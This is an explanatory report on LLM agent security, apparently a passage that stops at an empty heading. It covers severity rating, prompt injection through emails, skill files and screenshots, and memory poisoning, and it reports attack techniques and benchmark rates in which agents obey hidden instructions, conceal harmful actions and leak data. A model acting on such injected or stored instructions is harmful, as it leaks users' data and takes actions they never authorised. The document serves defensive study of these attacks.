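# How component risks in LLM agents lead to system-level harms, and how their severity is rated

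## What are an agent's components, and what do harm and severity mean?

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans steps, calls tools and acts on the results with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to sort customer requests, install software updates, handle purchasing and answer email. Besides the model, an agent has software that collects its input, a memory, a set of tools and whatever delivers its output to the outside world. Each of these can fail or be attacked. Security researchers try to trace how a weakness in one part harms the people who rely on the whole system, and to rate how severe that harm would be.

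The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which does the predicting or generating, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components into something people can use. The distinction matters more for agents than for chatbots because in an agent, another component acts on the model's output. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that a chatbot's failure often ends with bad text on a screen, unless a person or another component acts on it.

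### The working loop

A hypothetical office assistant reads its user's email, remembers the user's preferences, searches the company's files and sends messages. The user asks it to answer a supplier who wants to know the payment date for an order.

The first step is input processing, in which ordinary software picks up the request and fetches the supplier's email. The software then builds the context, the block of text the model will read. The context holds standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), the user's request, the email, descriptions of the available tools, and any saved notes that look relevant, such as a preference for short replies. The model reads all this and plans. It cannot open a file itself, so it writes a request for the file-search tool, with the order number as the search term. Other software runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model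 reads the updated context, finds the date, drafts a reply and calls the messaging tool. Finally, the assistant saves a note that this supplier likes written confirmation and tells the user that it has sent the reply.

A longer task might repeat the loop many times. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, reduces the loop to perception, cognition and execution. Baek and colleagues divide it further, treating the agent's goal and its record of progress as separate components alongside planning, memory and tools. They do this because an attacker can redirect an agent without damaging the model. Changing the objective is enough, since the agent will then reason soundly towards the wrong one. They also stress that this is a loop and not a pipeline, because the model reads the result of each action, so a bad result in round three becomes part of the input for round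 four.

The number of components in an agent depends on how it is divided. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber agencies in four other countries, lists the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Another division, into input processing, the model that plans, memory, tools and output generation, largely overlaps with this list and roughly follows the order in which an agent works.

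Memory is the component with the least clear boundaries. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists four kinds: the active context; long-term stores that software searches for relevant passages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG); records of past interactions; and the model's own weights, the numbers it learned in training. The office assistant's file search could count as memory or as a tool, but "tool" is the more natural label because the model calls it on demand.

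### What each component trusts

A component trusts something when it acts on it without checking where it came from. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, places a trust boundary wherever content, authority or state moves between parties with different privileges or assumptions about trust. The office assistant has such a boundary at nearly every step.

| Component | What it takes on trust | Where untrusted content can enter |
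|---|---|---|
| Input processing | That an incoming message is fit to work on | Any email, since anyone with the address can write one |
| The model that plans | The text in its context, whatever its origin | Emails, search results, tool descriptions and saved notes |
| Memory | That a note was accurate and legitimate when the assistant saved it | Notes that the assistant wrote after reading a hostile email |
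| Tools | That a call from the model reflects the user's wishes | Search terms, addresses and other values that the model copied from an email; files that other people can edit |
| Output generation | That the wording and the recipient are the ones the user wanted | Links, addresses and passages carried over from earlier steps |

The planning model is the most exposed component because material from every other component in the table can end up in its context. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents insert data from tools and memory into this context, which greatly widens the attack surface. Someone can therefore influence the assistant without using the inbox, for example by leaving a comment in a shared spreadsheet that a search later turns up. Prompt injection, meaning text that a model treats as an instruction although its source has no authority to give one, reaches the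 model through its context.

The model also relies on its tools working as described. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) observes that agents rarely verify this. Outside suppliers often provide the tools, and a tool definition that was harmless at first may later become harmful.

*AgentKernel* puts user instructions in its untrusted "input world", along with web pages, tool results and other agents. *SoK* (2026), a review of attack routes through agents' tools and autonomy, also leaves user input outside the trusted part of the system. A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate shows why even an employee's instructions may be unsafe to trust. An organisation gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow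 it.

*SoK* counts the planning model's weights and the system prompt among the parts whose compromise would undermine the whole system. It also treats the model's output as untrusted code that other software must validate before running it. These positions are consistent because a well-written email may be enough to make a model produce a bad request, even if nobody has tampered with the model.

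*AgentKernel* treats more of the agent as trusted, placing the reasoning engine, context and memory in a protected core. This is a sensible design target, but it does not describe the agents people actually run. The paper itself concedes that most current frameworks leave the crossings between its zones unguarded. Memory is the clearest example. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) draws one of its seven trust boundaries between memory and future sessions, because an agent may retrieve a note months after saving it. If the note does not record its origin, the model cannot identify it as text from a stranger's email.

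### Harm, risk and severity

Writers on agents borrow vocabulary from both safety and security, and don't always use it consistently. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explains that safety work tries to stop a system from damaging its surroundings, while security work tries to stop the surroundings, often hostile people, from damaging the system. An attack on an agent can involve both problems, as when an outsider gains influence over the system and the system then does damage outside.

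NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 handbook from the US standards agency, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, whether it arises from malice or human error. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, such as the office assistant's readiness to follow instructions in a supplier's email. Some papers use these terms more narrowly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) defines a threat as an adversary's goal, which excludes accidents.

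*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an AI system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Safety engineers use the term, and a hazard can exist without an attacker. For example, an assistant that can message anyone outside the company without asking first is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. Ghosh and colleagues define harm as the realized negative impact on users, systems or third parties, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach. If the payroll file reaches a stranger, that is a harm, and it is a system-level harm if it results from the behaviour of the whole agent and everything it connects to.

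NIST uses "impact" to mean the magnitude of the harm to expect. Likelihood combines the chance that someone or something starts the event within a stated period with the chance that the event, once started, causes harm. If there is a 50% chance that someone tries a given attack on the office assistant this year, and a 2% chance that the attempt causes harm, multiplying the two gives an overall likelihood of 1%. For deliberate attacks, assessors usually estimate the first chance from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, all of which are hard to know. Risk combines impact and likelihood, but NIST's model does not prescribe a formula for combining them.

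Severity is how bad a harm would be, and risk also takes into account how likely it is. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model that produces biased text to the disadvantage of some groups. Its severity is rated "critical" because many people could suffer serious consequences, and its likelihood is rated "occasional", which means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Neither rating determines the other. In the office, mailing the payroll to a stranger once in a decade is still more severe than misspelling a colleague's name every week. Deciding which to address first depends on risk, so it requires both ratings.

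The standard severity rating for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a score from 0 to 10 maintained by the non-profit FIRST. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists four bands for the current version: low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0), with "none" for a score of zero. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) excludes the number of customers affected and the money lost from the system's scope. FIRST has also said since version 3.1 that nobody should use CVSS alone to assess risk, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

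The four bands form an ordinal scale. Critical is worse than high, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse, and two mediums do not add up to a high. A glossary from InterPARES Trust reproduces a stricter standard for quantitative assessments, which requires the numbers to keep their proportions outside the assessment as well as inside it. Under that standard, a flaw that scores 8 would have to be twice as bad as one that scores 4. FIRST makes a weaker claim, that the scores show severity relative to other vulnerabilities.

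### Why a flaw in a component is not yet a harm

Suppose the office assistant's model tends to obey instructions hidden in emails. If the assistant can only show its user a summary, a hostile email produces a strange summary and probably no further harm. If the assistant can also search files and send messages, the same email can cause it to send the payroll to a stranger. The same component has the same flaw in both cases, but the harm differs because the rest of the system differs. NIST makes the general point in a footnote that the severity of a vulnerability depends on its context.

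The payroll leak also needs more than one weakness. The model has to follow the email's instructions, the file search has to reach payroll records that the task doesn't require, and the messaging tool has to accept an outside address without confirmation. Fixing any one of these would stop this leak. The last two hardly look like flaws on their own, since many employees can open sensitive files and write to outsiders. NIST explains that some vulnerabilities are not exposed until an attacker has exploited others, so it is more useful to study how a set of them works together than to study each one individually.

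The Australian Signals Directorate gives a larger example. A company lets an agent manage purchasing, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. A review that considered only the tool would have correctly rated it low-risk. The agencies conclude that "traditional component-level analysis is insufficient" and recommend methods that examine interactions across the whole system.

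Khlaaf reached a similar view from safety engineering. Failure modes and effects analysis, a method that AI researchers have borrowed from hardware safety, examines how each part might break and what would follow. It suits parts that wear out at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, because of its design, and fails again whenever the same conditions return. The assistant's messaging tool, for example, is in perfect working order when it sends the payroll.

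Harm can arise even without an attacker or a broken component. Ghosh and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to plan a user's day efficiently and cancels a doctor's appointment and family events to improve its productivity figures. Behaviour that is harmless in a model on its own can become a problem once the model controls a calendar.

The same paper pairs security failures with the harms they cause, and its pairs show how easily the two are confused. Prompt injection leads to an unintended and possibly dangerous tool action. Memory poisoning, the planting of false facts or instructions in what an agent stores, leads to unsafe decisions. Privilege escalation through tool misuse leads to the agent reading or changing protected data. Most of these outcomes are better read as intermediate steps, because the paper defines harm as a realized negative impact. An unsafe decision, for example,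 is an event inside the system and becomes a harm only if somebody loses money, privacy or a service as a result.

### Early component maps

Researchers were listing risks by component before agents were widely deployed. In *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided a language model system into an input module, the language model, a toolchain and an output module, and sorted 12 risks with 44 sub-topics among them. Most earlier taxonomies had classified the kinds of bad text a model might produce. With risks sorted by module, engineers could see where to look for the cause.

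The opening example shows that one harm can have several origins. A leak of private data can start in the input module, where a crafted prompt draws the data out, in the model, which may have learned the data in training, or in the toolchain. A flaw in an open-source software library, part of the toolchain, did expose ChatGPT users' chat histories. Each origin needs its own fix, because changing how prompts are handled won't repair a flawed library.

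The map suited the systems of its time. Its toolchain was mostly development software and hardware platforms, with external tools as one item. It had no memory module, and its output module returned a final response to the user. The office assistant's output can instead be a message to a supplier or a note in memory, and either may later come back as input.

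## How does text that an agent reads hijack its goal?

The office assistant's model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the whole sequence to work out what to write next. The system prompt and a stranger's email are both in that sequence. A database can receive a command separately from the values it applies to, so a customer's name never runs as a command. Cross (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that language models have no such separation.

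Developers use special markers to show where the user's message starts and which text came from a tool. They also train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) reviews several defences of this kind, including wrapping outside text in delimiters and Meta's SecAlign, which trains models to ignore any instruction that appears in data. These defences make a model less likely to obey instructions in an email, but they can't guarantee that it won't, because the model learns the ranking in training and no other software enforces it. The model still has to judge from wording and context whether a sentence is a request to carry out or a fact to report, and an attacker can choose the wording.

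### From an email to a changed plan

Suppose a stranger writes to the office assistant, posing as the supplier. The stranger asks an ordinary question about payment, then writes below it, in the style of a company procedure, that every reply about payments should include the current supplier list.

The user has asked for an answer to this email, so a paragraph in it about how to answer looks relevant to the model. If the model treats that paragraph as a real procedure, it adds a step to its plan and writes a valid request to the file-search tool. The search result then goes into the context, next to the request. In the next round, the model treats both as part of a job already under way, so it attaches the list to finish it. It sends the reply and tells the user that it has answered the supplier.

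The attack can fail at several points. The model may ignore the paragraph, warn the user about it, or fetch the list and then decline to send it. Prompt injection tests measure how often an attack succeeds at every step.

### Direct, indirect, skill-file and visual injection

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and types a message meant to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in third-party content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them as attempts to redirect the agent beyond the user's request. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection and may not know it is happening.

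Skill files don't fit neatly into either group. A skill is a folder that teaches an agent a task, such as making presentations, and its main file consists of instructions. The system prompt lists each skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the full file when it decides that the skill applies. Third parties write most skills and publish them in online marketplaces, and few users read them closely. Schmotz and colleagues describe a presentation skill whose design tips include an instruction to upload every finished document to an outside server. A defence that looks for instructions among data doesn't help, because the whole file is instructions and the user installed it so that the agent would follow them. Whether the upload is an attack depends on the company's policy, since the company may have approved the server for backups.

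Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, written by the company's red team in 2026, describes attacks on these agents that use text too small for people to read, interface elements outside the visible part of the screen, and images containing instructions. A user watching the agent could miss all of these. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had manipulated OpenAI's Atlas browser with a few words hidden in a Google Doc, and that OpenAI expected some attacks on AI browsers to persist.

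### A new goal, a detour or drift

It is tempting to call every successful injection a hijacked goal, but injected text can change an agent's behaviour in three ways.

The agent may adopt a new goal, such as spending the session collecting payroll files when it was asked to answer a supplier. Microsoft uses "goal hijacking" for a stealthy version of this, in which hostile instructions look like part of the legitimate task while "silently redirecting the agent's terminal goal", without fully compromising the agent. Microsoft added the category to separate how an attacker gets in from the objective the agent ends up pursuing, which the 2025 edition of its taxonomy did not clearly do.

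The agent may also keep its goal but take a harmful detour. For example, the assistant that sends out the supplier list still answers the email, as its user wanted. A detour is hard to notice because the agent finishes the job, and it doesn't fit Microsoft's definition well because the terminal goal never changed.

With drift, the agent's goal shifts over many turns. Microsoft's nearest category is session context contamination, in which an adversary introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning "without triggering safety controls at any individual step". For example, a document that the assistant reads in the morning describes an outside firm as a trusted partner, and by the afternoon the assistant is sending that firm drafts. No single message contained an order to do so. Microsoft's testers found the technique highly effective and difficult to detect during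 a year of work on deployed systems. Detecting it takes analysis of the whole session, which most of those systems did not have. Microsoft gives no success rates, however, so this is expert testimony and not a measurement. (Contamination that outlives the session, because the agent saves it to memory, is a separate problem.)

### A public competition

The best evidence on indirect injection comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

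The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent called tools for jobs such as shopping or finance, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario specified a harmless task, one place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action close to the task. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, or an agent fixing a bug might add a backdoor to the code. Under the distinction above, these harmful actions are more detours than new goals.

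An attack usually had to pass two judges. The first was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The second scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, meaning the reply must not reveal the injection or the harmful action. The organisers reasoned that users tend to read only the final answer, since the logs are too long to inspect. Both judges applied in 32 scenarios, only the first in seven, and only the second in two.

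Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, 0.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a trial round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 and Opus in 13. They also successfully attacked Meta's SecAlign, which was specially trained to resist such attacks. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). More capable models weren't reliably safer, as the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant.

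The concealment rule lowers these figures considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also satisfied the second judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% rate. When Opus took the harmful action, its reply satisfied the second judge about 24% of the time. For someone worried about the harmful action itself, whether or not the user finds out, the more relevant figure is the higher rate at which each model took the action.

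The most successful techniques fit the account of a missing boundary. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The one with the highest success rate, 4.3%, imitated the model's own reasoning, so that the attacker's conclusion looked like one the model had already reached. The organisers had switched off visible reasoning in most models, so this strategy may work differently on models that reason first. Another template, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Because models from so many companies share this flaw, it probably comes from the way they all learn to follow instructions.

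Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on what one injection in one turn can do. Their reason is that participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers rarely do. But the rates average over every attempt, including beginners' experiments, and a real attacker could start from attacks that already work. When the organisers reran 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks on all the models, the attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. The contest could not measure drift, because each attacker had one injection and each agent one turn.

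### Instructions inside skill files

Skill-Inject, the benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, tests agents on hostile instructions placed in files that they have good reason to follow. It contains 23 skills and 202 pairings of an injection with a user's task. In 76 of the pairings, the injection is obviously harmful, such as deleting the file system or encrypting the user's files for ransom. The other 126 use contextual injections, which are instructions that could be legitimate, like the upload to a backup server.

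The researchers ran each contextual injection under three conditions: no policy, a system prompt policy that authorised the action, and one that forbade it. Obeying the injection is correct when the policy authorises the action, a clear failure when the policy forbids it, and arguable when there is no policy.

With no policy, agents followed between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the contextual injections. Agents given a policy often disobeyed it. Averaged over three models, they followed 26.1% of the injections that the policy forbade and only 43.1% of those that it authorised. When the attacker could also write one sentence in the skill's short description, which the agent loads at the start, the share of forbidden injections that agents followed rose to 43.7%.

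Obvious injections, which should never work, succeeded in 68.3% of runs with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, 62.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, 46.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Moving the harmful step from the text into a script that came with the skill raised success from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious injections and from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it. Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to screen skills before installation. The models caught most of the malicious skills, but many of them also rejected skills whose unusual instructions the policy had approved.

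These rates are far above the competition's, but the two aren't comparable because Skill-Inject did not require concealment and the attempts it counts include no beginners' experiments. Haiku was the weakest of the three Claude models in the competition but the strongest against obvious injections in skills, so a model's resistance to one kind of injection is a poor guide to its resistance to another.

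### What developers report for newer models

The models in both studies are now at least a generation old, and developers have since trained models intensively to resist injection. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learns by playing against defending models. In the indirect injection test described in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-Red attacks agents in scenarios similar to the competition's and controls a single message in each. The score averages over all attempts, so a robustness of 97% means that 3 attempts in 100 succeeded.

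| Model | Results published | Direct injections resisted | Indirect injections resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 99.79% | 95.80% |

The first row repeats the failure rates from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The October results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers the models behind paid and free ChatGPT. A Chinese-language news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the same figures and confirms that they come from GPT-Red. The 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol is therefore the share of an automated attacker's attempts that the model withstood. It doesn't measure the share of real emails that an agent handles safely or the share of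 attackers who fail. None of these models is OpenAI's newest, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

The share of attacks that succeeded against Astra fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Progress elsewhere is less even. Indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna and 4.20% of the time against GPT-6 Luna, so either the newer model is more vulnerable or the attacker has improved.

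How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the attacker. The Decoder reported that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and scaled up the approach for Astra. High scores against GPT-Red therefore partly reflect training on its attacks, and a new attacker might succeed more often.

### Likelihood is not severity

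An attack success rate estimates one part of likelihood, the chance that an attempt works. It doesn't measure the chance that somebody tries, which NIST's method also counts, or how bad the result would be. In the competition, a missed deadline and a backdoor each counted as one success, and in Skill-Inject, slanted output counted the same as a wiped disk. So if a model's rate falls from 2% to 1%, the attacks that still succeed could be the trivial ones or the disastrous ones.

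The software developer Simon Willison describes a challenge in which people made about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email agent. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, its prompt included rules against injection, and every attempt failed. If the attempts had been independent and typical of real attacks, this would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. That advice is sound, because a low success rate doesn't limit the damage from an attack that succeeds, which would be far greater if the secret were the key to a company's bank account than if it were a test password.

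## How does poisoned memory make a compromise last?

An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the context that holds it. When the office assistant finishes a session, its software discards the context, and the stranger's email can do no more harm unless the assistant opens it again. But if the assistant saves to memory an instruction to include the supplier list in replies about payments, that instruction can return to its context next month, when the user is writing to a different supplier. Such memory poisoning creates a persistent compromise, in which the attacker's influence outlasts the session where it began.

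### What an agent remembers

Besides the session context, an agent's memory can include a user profile, retrieved documents and stored experience. A user profile holds short facts about one person, and some assistants load the whole profile into every conversation. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT as an example. In such a design, a false entry enters the model's context in every later conversation.

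An attacker may be able to poison the retrieved documents with only permission to edit one file. Microsoft's 2025 white paper *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes an employee who adds praise to the feedback file that an agent uses for performance reviews. Stored experience consists of records of earlier tasks, which the agent retrieves as examples to imitate, so it may imitate a false record too.

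### From one document to a standing rule

A poisoning attack has four stages. The agent writes the attacker's content to a store, the store keeps it, the agent retrieves it in a later session, and the agent acts on it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gives an example in which an attacker hides a payment instruction, valid only until 30 June, in a supplier's onboarding document. An agent reviews the document in May and saves the instruction as a supplier preference without its expiry date. On 13 July, it retrieves the preference and pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

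The compromise becomes persistent once the memory store saves the poisoned content. Until then, ending the session ends the attack. After that, deleting the original document or blocking its sender doesn't stop the attack, because the agent has its own copy. How often the stored content does harm then depends on how often the agent retrieves it and acts on it.

Writing and keeping are separate stages because memory software usually rewrites what it receives. Rewriting sometimes protects the user. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model to extract facts from each session, kept a recognisable trace of a planted instruction in 61% of runs, compared with 98% or 99% for four other systems. But rewriting can also help the attacker, as it did when the agent dropped the expiry date.

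Chen and colleagues measured all four stages on 310 cases from coding and science, daily life and office work. In each case, the agent encounters the malicious content during an ordinary task. In a new session, the user then makes a harmless request that gives the agent a reason to look the content up. The researchers ran every case once on each of the 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models.

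On average, the agents wrote to memory in 91.1% of cases, and the stored content kept its malicious meaning in 84.2%. The agents retrieved that content in 76.1% of cases, it influenced their decisions in 53.7%, and it had the intended external effect in 50.3%. The attacks therefore failed most often after retrieval, when the malicious content did not influence the agent's decision. A language model judged most of these stages and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time, so small differences between the figures are not reliable.

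### Copies and shared stores

An agent that acts on a poisoned note may save a record of what it did, and that record can also contain the note's instruction. Yang and colleagues call this propagation. They tested attacks tuned to each memory system. In 63% of the later sessions where the system A-MEM returned poisoned content, that content included at least one new or altered entry, with or without the original.

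A shared store extends the compromise to people who never saw the attacker's content. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied a hospital-records agent whose memory serves all staff, because one clinician's question often helps answer another's. The attacker is an ordinary user who tells the agent in a query that a patient's data has moved to a different patient number. If the agent saves the exchange, a doctor who later asks about that patient may receive someone else's history. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) also describes agent worms, which use shared memory to spread across platforms.

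### Microsoft's email assistant

In April 2025 Microsoft published a case study, detailed in the white paper by Bryan and colleagues, in which its red team corrupted an agent's memory and used it to steal data. The agent was an email assistant running on GPT-4o, with tools for reading and writing its own memory. It could answer an email, ignore it or notify its user.

The attack was one ordinary-looking email, sent before all the others. It contained an instruction to forward future correspondence about the company's internal code to an outside address, and the assistant saved the instruction among its stored facts. The testers then sent 30 harmless emails, 10 of which were about code and called for a reply.

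At first the attack worked 4 times out of 10. In the failures, the assistant had replied without searching its memory, so the planted instruction never reached the context. The testers then changed the system prompt to tell the assistant to search its memory before responding to any email, and the success rate rose to over 80%. Ten emails are too few to give a precise rate, but the increase clearly came from the assistant searching its memory more often. This is a problem for developers because telling an assistant to consult its memory is also a sensible way to make it more useful.

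The user would have had little reason to suspect anything, since the assistant handled unrelated emails correctly. Its replies often mentioned the forwarding at first, but a reworded instruction made the behaviour much harder to notice. In a later year of tests on deployed agents, Microsoft frequently found memory poisoning, often combined with indirect injection.

### False memories that wait

Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models against an attacker who controls only a document that the user shares. The attacker can't see the user's memory or take part in later conversations. They used a language model to develop a reusable payload and tried it on 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. In 500 pairings, the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, for example, that the user prefers a particular brand. In the other 200, it was a rule about actions, such as always uploading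 exported files to a particular server.

When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the conversational memories and 91.5% of the action rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the memories and 6.5% of the rules. The quality of the payload made a large difference. For conversational memories, an older technique that hides the false memory in a fake user review worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time.

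The researchers then placed false memories among genuine ones and started new conversations. A separate model chose which memories to load, and it retrieved an action rule for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When a rule was loaded for a related task, agents followed it 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. With all stages combined, attacks using action rules succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

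Claude's resistance was mostly a reluctance to save the rules. A rule that entered its memory by another route would meet much less resistance.

System prompt instructions not to form memories from outside content helped some models greatly. With the best version, the share of conversational memories that Kimi K2.6 saved fell to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the researchers let the attacker adapt to this defence.

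### Why the success rates differ

The studies measure different things under different assumptions, so their headline rates don't form a ranking of agents.

| Study | Attacker's way in | Memory before the attack | How the agent finds memories | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues | One email | No earlier incoming emails | It decides whether to search | 4 of 10 emails, then over 80% |
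| Chen and colleagues | A file or a direct instruction | Genuine memories on the same topic | Each memory system's own search | 50.3% of cases |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document the user shares | Genuine memories | A separate model selects them | 3% to 66% of related tasks (action rules) |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | Queries from an ordinary user | None, then six records | Closest wording | 62%, then about 7% (GPT-4o-mini) |
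| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | About 50 sessions of conversation | Each memory system's own search | 0% to 5.3% of later tasks |

Existing memories made the largest difference to the attack's success. In the hospital study, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but only about 7% of the time when it held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. The agent retrieved the three records whose spelling was closest to the new query, and genuine records about the patient usually matched the query more closely than the poisoned ones. When the agent retrieved ten records, success rose to 38% because the poisoned ones could be included as well.

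Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital, where the agent might have millions of records. A poisoned record competes only with records that resemble the query, so a new patient with a short history might have little protection however large the store is. They also tested only one pair of patients and two small, older models.

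Yang and colleagues, including Severi, who led Microsoft's email case study, show more clearly how a full memory affects an attack. They planted one instruction in a tool result and followed agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna through later tasks. Filling the memory beforehand with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation weakened the attack on all five memory systems, but stopped it completely only on Letta.

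Chen and colleagues assume that the malicious content reaches the agent, in some cases as an instruction typed into the session, and they don't model how the attacker gained that access. They also design each later request to give the agent a natural reason to retrieve the content. They therefore measured their 50.3% figure under conditions that favour the attacker, and it would be a poor estimate of the risk from a random email.

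### Attempts in the wild

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were already trying to poison the memories of AI assistants for advertising, using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking such a button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled message containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the text arrives as the user's message, a defence that treats only outside documents as untrusted would miss it.

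Over a 60-day period, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links in email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, and some were in health or finance. Free tools for making the buttons were offered as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations. It says that effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The report is good evidence that people outside laboratories use the technique, but it does not show that the attempts caused harm.

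### What persistence does to severity

The prompt injection tests described earlier count one attempt in one session. That is a poor way to judge harm when an agent has memory, because one successful attack can affect many later tasks. In Yang and colleagues' test with a full memory, agents using the system Memora carried out the attacker's objective in only 5.3% of later tasks, but they did so at least once in 45% of runs, which averaged about 22 tasks each. When Letta started with an empty memory, its agents still carried out the objective in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack.

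The delay between planting and harm makes poisoned memory harder to detect. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests an attack in which a planted email lies dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic such as health, tax or finance, and the agent then sends the user's personal information to the attacker. By then, the email may be weeks old, and nothing in the current session looks hostile. Some assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, let users view and delete saved memories, but others store them in a form users cannot inspect.

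Filtering out poisoned entries before they enter memory would reduce the need to find them later, but filters can reject harmless entries and accept poisoned ones. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned.

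### Repairing what the agent has stored

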